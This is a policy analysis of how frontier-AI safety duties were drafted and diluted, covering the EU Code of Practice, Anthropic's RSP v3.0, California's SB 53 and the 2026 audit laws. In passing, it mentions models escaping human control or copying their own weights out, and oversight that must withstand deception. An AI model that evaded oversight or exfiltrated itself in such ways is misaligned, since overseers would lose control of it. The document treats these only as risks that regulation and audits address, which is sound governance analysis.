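The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety and security. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper that suggested the threshold of 10^26 operations, was a vice-chair of another. The resulting safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is addressed to developers of models with systemic risk.

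Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties that Article 55 of the AI Act places on these developers are binding whether they sign or not. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission's AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

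The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026, and in 2027 it will be able to enforce them for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Code turns METR's four steps into a detailed procedure. Every signatory must write a framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the protections each tier would require. It then tests the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not,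 the signatory must add protections and assess the model again before proceeding, and it may have to restrict the model's release or recall it.

| METR's condition | Seoul commitments | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be ready to pause | No development or deployment "in the extreme": kept | Proceed only if risks are acceptable: kept |
| Tests must be reliable | Methods may change as the science develops: weakened | Allow a safety margin for flawed tests: turned into a duty |
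| Let outsiders check, and change the policy openly | Publish the framework and explain changes: kept | Full text and list of changes go to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary: turned into a duty, weakened for the public |
| Admit it openly if rivals' behaviour leads you to exceed your limits | Nothing: dropped | Nothing: dropped |
| Voluntary policies do not replace regulation | Nothing: dropped | The AI Act's binding duties apply to everyone covered: kept |

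The duties in the last column bind only companies that signed the Code, except where the AI Act itself contains the same duty. The Code omits METR's fourth condition, which made an exception for a company whose rivals are reckless. This makes the Code stricter on paper, because a signatory that judged its own model's risks unacceptable could not use a competitor's behaviour as an excuse.

The companies at Seoul treated the immaturity of the tests as a reason to keep their freedom to change methods. The Code instead requires extra caution because of it. Its safety margin must allow for tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, for improvements made after the tests, and for users who get around the safeguards.

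Congress had also used a safety margin to deal with missing data on children and pesticides, but it specified a factor of ten. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin. The drafters may have avoided a number for the same reason Anthropic dropped one. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer between current models and the next danger threshold, which the company removed in October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. A regulator could still have imposed a number as a precaution, as Congress did. Because the Code doesn't set one, the AI Office has to argue about whether each company's margin is large enough.

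The evidence linking company policies to the Code is weaker than the evidence linking ACGIH's booklet to workplace law. Anthropic (2026) claimed that its policy and others like it had helped to inform the Code, which is plausible but also flattering to Anthropic. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, went further and called company frameworks a foundation for the EU's rules. They thanked Anderljung, who had helped to write the Code, for comments. The company policies and the Code also share a structure of capability tiers, tests and conditional safeguards, which is distinctive enough that the drafters are unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

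### What happened to RAND's security levels

The drafters also had to decide how well a developer should guard its weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* had set out a scale from SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker that the defences should stop. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 should stop state-level attackers. SL5 should stop top-priority operations by the institutions with the greatest hacking abilities. In passages that Anthropic quotes, RAND warned that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

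The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, with one round of drafting to go. There is indirect evidence that RAND's SL3 was then the minimum. An early version of METR's sample framework, which used the Code's term "systemic risk tiers", required at least SL3 security. The August 2025 version (METR, 2025), which followed the final Code, described specific measures, such as encrypting weights and limiting unmonitored access to them.

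The final Code kept RAND's report only as an example. When signatories explain to the AI Office how their security meets their goal, they describe how far it matches international standards or "other relevant guidance", such as RAND's report. The Code doesn't require them to reach any of RAND's security levels. By the criteria used for the earlier cases, the drafters weakened the reference into a suggestion.

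The Code kept more of the substance. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. That minimum is close to SL3. The Code also lists security measures, such as encrypting stored weights, checking the backgrounds of employees with access, and isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It is exempt from the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

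This approach lets companies update their defences without waiting for a new edition of RAND's report, which avoids the problem OSHA created when it copied one edition of a private association's list into law. However, it leaves the AI Office without a common scale for comparing companies. It also covers state hackers only if the company expects them to attack, so a company that underestimates how attractive its model is to them could set its goal too low.

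### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with more dangerous capabilities requiring a higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

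The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. In May 2025 the company had responded to this kind of uncertainty by activating its third level of safeguards, which included filters to block dangerous requests and answers. But it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

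The second reason was that governments had been slow to regulate and the policy climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic illustrated this with RAND's warning about SL5.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security at about RAND's SL4 is now a recommendation. The company also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models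 every three to six months.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgment of other companies' work.

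METR had anticipated this problem in 2023, but its exception was for a company that already faced unacceptable risks from rivals and had no other options. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and changed its policy in preparation. METR's exception would also have required the company to declare that its work was unsafe, which Anthropic did not have to do.

Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was replacing firm barriers to releasing models with arguments that it itself found reasonable.

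Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, although their first reaction had been negative. They pointed out that the pledge had always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed it whenever a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that the company would have paused, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

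Williams and Freund also reported Anthropic's argument that a pause rule creates a bad incentive. A company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. This is a good argument against letting the company judge its own results, but a weaker one for dropping the rule, since an outside body could judge them.

The argument about competition also supports regulation, which could impose the same limits on every developer. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic should push harder for it. In the United States, the next federal step was voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government review but forbade mandatory licensing.

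### What a law can enforce

A company can easily rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval for version 3.0, after consulting a trust it had set up, and it issued version 3.1 five weeks later. It had made smaller changes before. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that this level's security had to stop. Anthropic's explanation, that the dangers in question did not justify protection against such insiders, may be correct, but no outside body had to approve the change.

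Under the Code, a signatory can rewrite its framework, but it must send the unredacted new version to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days, with a list of what it changed and why. At least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and record any times it did not follow the framework. Before releasing a model, it must report its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials do not have to rely entirely on the company's summary.

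Officials can check duties like these without deciding how dangerous a model is. They can easily establish whether a company submitted its framework on time, ran the tests it promised, or reported a theft of model weights within the five days the Code allows. They can also check whether it released a model without the protections its own framework required for the tier the model had reached.

It is much harder to show that the company put its tiers in the wrong place. The Code, written by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable, but does not define an acceptable level. It defines "best practice" partly by what developers of these models accept, so that benchmark could fall if the whole industry lowered its standards. Workplace exposure limits had a similar weakness, since Roach and Rappaport found that many matched what industry could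 already achieve. The Code guards against falling standards to some extent by requiring the state of the art in many places, including for the framework itself.

The AI Act provides a stronger safeguard because a company cannot remove its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks by editing its framework. If a signatory weakened its tiers until almost nothing counted as dangerous, the Commission could argue that it had violated Article 55 even if it had followed its own framework exactly. The Commission would then have to prove what adequate protection would have been, using the same immature tests that troubled METR and Anthropic. Officials could not make this argument under a law that only required companies to publish a framework, or only to follow what they published. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework.

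Anthropic now keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its voluntary policy leaves any legal requirements that go beyond it to such documents. Dropping the pause pledge therefore did not by itself change the company's legal duties. But separating the two gives any company a reason to put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which it can abandon with few legal consequences, and to promise no more than the law requires in the one that officials can enforce.

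## The California Report on Frontier AI Policy and SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill and asking three scholars how the state should proceed. The scholars published their advice, and a legislative committee twice compared the bill with it, so readers can trace almost clause by clause how the advice entered the law.

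### A veto and a request for advice

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these requirements. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

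Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes his reasons. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading.

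That same month he asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They released a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The expert reviewers included Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped write the EU's Code of Practice.

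Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) released the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. They set out eight principles for state officials to consider and declined to argue for or against any bill.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy answered Newsom's call for evidence partly by urging lawmakers to consider simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as records of past harm. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The final version added warnings from AI companies, including OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. The report still called the evidence on the gravest risks inconclusive. It advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people can already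 do with older tools such as search engines.

### What the scholars recommended, and with what limits

The scholars thought that AI companies disclosed far too little. They cited an index of major developers' openness, in which the average scores for 2024 were 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on what happens once people use the models. They wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and effects on the economy and society. But they said disclosure is often not enough to hold companies accountable, because someone has to check what companies disclose. They called this combination of disclosure and checking "trust but verify". They also accepted that some details would help attackers and should go only to a government agency or an approved auditor.

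The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called third-party risk assessment "essential". It defined a third party strictly, as someone with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, so a contractor hired by the developer is a second party. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so someone who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report therefore favoured a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that companies cannot punish researchers for testing in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for one in March 2024. Commenters on the draft warned that the field was immature, with no agreed standards for evaluations and little access to the models.

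Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous without breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports. They did not settle whether to protect contractors too, since wider coverage improves accountability but costs companies more.

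Their fourth proposal was adverse event reporting, in which a government collects accounts of harm after a product is in use, as American agencies do for vaccines and aircraft. Developers would have to report, and users could. The scholars advised starting with a short, precise list of events and widening it as officials learned more, so that serious reports would not be lost among trivial ones. They warned that agencies would need staff to read the reports, and that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory.

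The scholars were most cautious about thresholds. Like Heim and Koessler, they thought that lawmakers should not use compute alone and that it worked best, if at all, as an initial filter. One reason was that compute doesn't measure how many people use a model or for what. They also warned against generic tests of company size. A small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, while a size test might cover a huge firm in another industry that was only trying AI out.

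Whatever lawmakers chose, they would need a way to change the number and, if necessary, replace the metric. The scholars suggested asking three questions about any candidate metric: how early developers can know they are covered, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### How the advice entered the bill

The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53, by 37 votes to none, before Wiener amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the amended bill "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report", but the scholars who wrote the report had not endorsed the bill.

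In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In their letter of support, they acknowledged that the scholars had not endorsed any legislation, but called the report the foundation for SB 53.

The findings of SB 53, which open the bill by explaining why legislators are acting, named the scholars' working group and praised its principles. The July version also listed five things for the state's Attorney General to consider before changing the definition of a covered developer. Three of them were the scholars' three tests for a metric, in the same order, including the unusual phrase "external verifiability". This is much firmer evidence that the bill drew on outside work than there is for Biden's executive order,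 which cited no outside study for its compute threshold.

It is less clear how different the law would have been without the report. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protection and the 10^26 threshold before the scholars began work. The scholars probably had more influence on Wiener's shift from liability for harm towards disclosure. Newsom had also requested their advice himself, which may have made it easier for him to sign a second bill from the same senator.

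The findings in the bill of 8 July were selective, too. The report's sixth principle lists three ways to increase transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The findings repeated that sentence almost word for word but left out third-party evaluations. They also repeated the fifth principle, on the benefits of transparency, without its closing words about a trust-but-verify approach. The most likely explanation is that the drafters removed these parts because the bill required no outside checks. Someone who read only the findings would think that the report had called for disclosure and little else.

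Opponents also quoted the report, but mostly its caveats rather than the recommendations that the sponsors had mostly quoted. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups cited the doubts it raised about compute when they objected that the bill regulated large developers and ignored risky small ones. They cited its warning about publishing vulnerabilities to argue for less detailed disclosures, and its advice on marginal risk to argue for narrower definitions.

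### What changed between July and September

At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that made the bill stricter. The most important required an annual audit of every large developer, starting in 2030. The committee argued that letting developers check themselves would be like letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 to give the small auditing industry about four years to grow.

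By the next hearing, the bill no longer included the audits. In its analysis of 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee changed its description of the bill accordingly, from incorporating "major provisions and recommendations" from the report in July to incorporating "some" of the recommendations in September.

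In the table, the July bill includes the amendments from the July hearing. The September bill is the 5 September version, which the committee analysed less than three weeks before Newsom signed the law.

| Subject | Scholars' advice | July bill | September bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment is essential | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits, but large developers describe their use of outside assessors: weakened |
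| Independent researchers | Create a safe harbour | Nothing | Nothing: dropped |
| Who is covered | Use compute only as a first filter, and avoid generic tests of company size | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Basic duties above 10^26 operations, full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million: weakened |
| Changing the threshold | Be ready to replace the number and the metric | Attorney General may redefine who is covered | Department of Technology makes annual recommendations to the Legislature: weakened |
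| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of legal but dangerous acts | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents: weakened |
| Incident reports | Start with a narrow list, then widen it | Includes any theft of model weights | Includes theft only if it leads to death or injury: first half kept, second half dropped |
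| Models used inside the company | Oversee internal testing too | Developers publish their risk assessments | Developers send confidential summaries to the state: weakened for the public |
| Maximum penalty | No figure | $10 million | $1 million |

In July the committee tried to respect the scholars' caveat that compute should not be used alone by adding a second condition, revenue above $100 million. It took the figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic, a company that the law would cover. But the scholars had also warned against generic tests of company size, and revenue is one. They did allow for exemptions based on revenue where lawmakers want to protect startups. The test makes sense for that purpose because it identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it does not identify dangerous models.

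The September bill raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, so fewer companies had to meet all its duties, but it also gave some duties to companies the July bill would have exempted. Suppose three companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their annual revenues are $50 million, $300 million and $600 million. The July bill would have exempted the first and applied all its duties to the other two. Under the September bill, only the $600 million company has to publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The other two must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which reveal little about danger. They must also report critical incidents and may not retaliate against protected whistleblowers.

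Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the most expensive models, then signed SB 53, whose full duties also depend on the developer's revenue. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer would have faced audits and a possible ban on release under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it mainly has to publish documents. Covering a harmless model by mistake therefore burdens the developer much less. But SB 53 does no more than SB 1047 about dangerous small models, so his worry about a false sense of security applies to both.

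The definition of a critical safety incident became narrower as well as shorter. In July it covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, as well as the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The September version dropped the second event and limited the first to cases that result in death or bodily injury. This avoids a report every time an employee opens a file without permission, but it also means that a developer whose model weights were stolen would have no duty under this definition to tell California until someone was injured or killed. The EU's Code gives its signatories five days to report such a theft.

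The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable incidents and suggested that lawmakers consider letting an agency widen it. Neither version of the bill gave an agency that power. The annual recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents developers must report.

The July bill said that the Attorney General "may" adopt a new definition of the threshold each year, so the office could change the rule but did not have to examine it. The September bill requires the Department of Technology to examine the definitions every year but lets it only recommend changes. The trade groups had argued that such decisions belonged to the Legislature and that the Attorney General's office lacked expertise, which are reasonable objections to handing over the power. But the 10^26 threshold now stays in force until legislators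 pass another bill, however outdated it becomes. Legislators will receive a yearly reminder, which the 1971 workplace exposure limits did not provide for.

Contractors and most ordinary employees lost their whistleblower protection. An older California law still protects an engineer who does not work on safety if they report a violation of the law, including SB 53, but not if they report a serious danger that breaks no rule. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had singled out this gap, and the September bill closes it only for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents.

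One caveat did become a legal rule. The September bill excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information from a model that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. This is close to the scholars' idea of marginal risk, which the trade groups had asked legislators to adopt. How much the bill excludes will depend on how "form" is interpreted. A model that assembles scattered papers into working instructions for a weapon has arguably produced something that was not available before, even if every fact was public.

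### No safe harbour for independent researchers

Neither the July nor the September bill protected independent researchers who test models without a company's permission. The July bill came closest. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop firms hired to assess their catastrophic risks from warning the Attorney General or a federal authority. The committee's summary of the September bill omits that rule.

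The committee justified the audits by quoting the scholars at length on the value of independent testers, but the audits would not have filled the gap. Each developer would have chosen and hired its own auditor, which in the scholars' terms is closer to a second party. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, but not whether the model was dangerous. The audits that legislators removed would have been useful, but they were not quite what the scholars had described.

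A safe harbour would have needed no new agency or auditing industry. Lawmakers would have had to define good-faith research, so that criminals could not claim to be testing a model, and decide how much warning a researcher must give a company before publishing a flaw. Neither the sponsors nor the opponents discussed the idea in the letters that the committee printed, so industry pressure is a less likely explanation for its absence than for the removal of the audits. The safe harbour may have been left out because no one pushed for it.

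### Arguments over the narrower law

The trade groups had a good case that parts of the July bill were hard to enforce. The bill used three overlapping terms for danger, and one of them included any capacity to "assist in a cyberattack", which ordinary software also has. The September bill merged two of the terms and dropped that phrase. It also explicitly required a large developer to comply with its own framework, where the July bill had used the word "implement". A company that skips a test it promised to run therefore clearly breaks the law. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

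The argument about burden is more mixed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that detailed protocols would drain startups' resources, but the amendments from the July hearing exempted companies with revenue below $100 million. The group also attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold that had been in SB 1047 but was not in the July bill. The sponsors replied that large developers already did most of what the bill required, and Bommasani and colleagues had noted that much of the information already existed inside the companies and would cost little to share. Burden is a better argument against annual audits, which are new work, than against publishing assessments that a company has already made.

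Publication has other drawbacks. An assessment of a model that a company uses only internally might reveal weaknesses in its security, and a company may write more candidly for a state office than for its website. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy accepted confidential disclosure for sensitive material. But it also wanted lawmakers to generally favour disclosure to the public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to look for it. In July the committee stressed that the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release, but the September bill keeps the evidence about that period from the public.

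Fear of a veto is a plausible but undocumented motive for narrowing SB 53. Legislators often narrow a bill because a veto is likely, and Newsom had already vetoed one. A modest law that he signed would protect people more than a strict bill that he rejected. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor's office clearly took part. But the announcement does not mention a threatened veto, and the committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns.

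The amendments had not won over the bill's opponents by the September hearing. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended further. It added that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text. Anthropic had come out in support of the bill.

The critics' best point is that the cuts together weaken enforcement. Without auditors, the Attorney General has to learn about a broken promise from the company's own documents, an incident report or an insider. Legislators also reduced what companies must report as an incident and withdrew protection from contractors, who include some of the people best placed to notice a skipped test. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without a settled theory of AI risk, given access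 to records and staff who can read them. The usual defence of dropping the audits, that the science of evaluating models is immature, is therefore weaker than it sounds. The requirement would also not have started until 2030, and dropping it removed a reason to build an auditing industry before then, though audits soon returned in other proposals.

The September bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which mainly reduced the threat to repeat offenders. The July bill had reserved the $10 million penalty for a developer that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe and had done so before. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company with full duties under the law, so a fine alone is unlikely to deter such a company.

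According to Newsom's announcement, the law "builds on" the report. In the same document, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were more measured, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles, including "trust but verify". Their wording is fair, since the law requires a good deal of disclosure but provides few ways to verify it.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and by design the public can see only part of how it is working. Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish and compare successive versions. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would also be public. But the law exempts incident reports, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, from public records requests. It also exempts whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General and developers' assessments of the models they use internally.

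From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by the same date. It could advise legislators to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of what models can do.

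A low count of incidents in the first summary will be hard to interpret. Developers might have had few serious incidents, or they might have had thefts and near misses that the definition excludes because nobody was hurt. They might also have left incidents unreported, as Bommasani and colleagues noted often happens with adverse reactions to vaccines. Officials in 1958 had similar trouble interpreting the clean safety record of nuclear weapons.

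## Audit proposals and the laws and accord of 2026

California's legislators removed annual audits from SB 53 in September 2025, but in July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a system for approving auditors. The same month, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump in which they promised to bring in outside auditors.

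Two American nonprofits had been pressing for outside audits. Fathom proposed rewarding developers that volunteered for them, while the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted the law to require them. Either kind of audit is of little use if the developer controls the auditor, withholds information, keeps the findings to itself or faces no consequences for failing.

### A reward or a requirement

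Fathom wants state-approved private organisations, which it calls independent verification organisations, to check AI models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the outside group behind it. The versions of the bill that Senator Jerry McNerney put forward in 2025, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, are therefore good evidence of Fathom's plan, though he may have changed some details.

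In those versions, the state's Attorney General would approve a private body for three years at a time. The body would have to present a plan for limiting the risks of the models it certified, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously. It would write its own safety requirements, certify models that met them and decertify any that fell short. A developer with a certificate would have stronger protection against lawsuits.

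Private bodies can update their tests much faster than a government agency can. OSHA, for example, still enforces many exposure limits from 1968. The danger is that developers will look for the easiest certificate and that certifiers will lower their standards to win customers. A later version, from 2025, reduced this danger by requiring the Attorney General to set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for the bodies' plans.

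AVERI supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do. AVERI wants auditors to check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to information the company keeps from the public. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checks that could withstand attempts at deception.

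A compulsory audit needs no reward. Fathom's plan did, because a developer could decline to seek a certificate.

### What became of the legal protection

Suppose a hospital uses a certified model to calculate doses, and the model gives a patient ten times too much of a drug. The patient sues the developer for the injury.

McNerney's first version gave the developer an affirmative defence. The developer could avoid liability, however careless it had been, by proving that the model had a certificate when the patient was injured. Under the next version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the patient could rebut this with evidence of carelessness. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed few verdicts, but it would still have given a private certificate official weight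 in court.

McNerney rewrote the bill in January 2026 and removed the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. In the hospital case, the developer can show the jury its audit, and the patient's lawyers can reply that the auditor missed the flaw. A court would probably have allowed both arguments even without SB 813.

There was good reason to remove the protection, because if certifiers had approved unsafe models, the people those models injured would have borne part of the cost. Under the 1996 pesticide law, gaps in the evidence count against the manufacturer, whereas an easily obtained AI certificate would have made them count in the developer's favor. But the protection was also developers' main reason to volunteer, and McNerney kept the scheme voluntary without replacing it with a comparable reward.

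### California approves auditors but requires no audits

The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the bill became law on 9 September. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

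| 2025 versions of SB 813 | SB 813 as enacted | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state approves private bodies | The Government Operations Agency designates them | Kept |
| The Attorney General sets rules on conflicts of interest | The agency must consider independence when it sets its criteria | Kept |
| The body certifies models and can decertify them | No certificates | Dropped |
| Annual report on whether tests and safeguards are adequate | Annual report on the body's methods, governance and funding | Weakened |
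| A certificate gives the developer a defence, later a presumption of reasonable care | An audit is relevant evidence | Weakened |

The fourth row means that legislators will learn how each organisation works and who funds it, but not what it found. The law does not require anyone to publish the result of an audit. A developer that does badly in an audit has no certificate to lose, and the law creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. The agency's main power is over the auditors. It can suspend or end their designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work.

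The law is fairly specific about auditors' independence. The agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the developer's control and has no operational or management dependence on it. The developer may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. A less direct conflict of interest remains, because a developer can decline to rehire an auditor that reports serious faults.

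Senator Jerry McNerney's office linked the bill to Newsom's expert panel, which had recommended third-party evaluations. Since McNerney is the bill's author, this is good evidence that the panel influenced it. But Bommasani and colleagues would count an auditor that the developer hires and pays as a second party, not a third, so the law adopts part of their recommendation but weakens it.

McNerney also narrowed what counts as an audit. An earlier version defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version defines it as a check of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so their audits would include the controls for doing so. A company with a weak framework could pass if it kept careful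 records. Designated organisations must also have expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, so some may offer deeper evaluations, but a developer can choose not to buy one.

Of AVERI's conditions, SB 813 falls furthest short of the one on access. It gives auditors no right to examine a model, its training records or the company's internal test results. Auditors will see only what they can negotiate in a contract, and a developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can look for another or do without one.

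Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. McNerney had meant the two bills to work together, since some earlier versions of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law. The registry could help a customer or court identify an unsuitable auditor, but it does not require developers to use a suitable one.

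### Illinois requires audits, and New York does not

Illinois's SB 315 contains the same transparency requirements as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, but also requires third-party audits of whether companies comply with their own safety policies. The RAISE Act therefore leaves New York in roughly the same position as California, with mandatory disclosure but no mandatory outside check.

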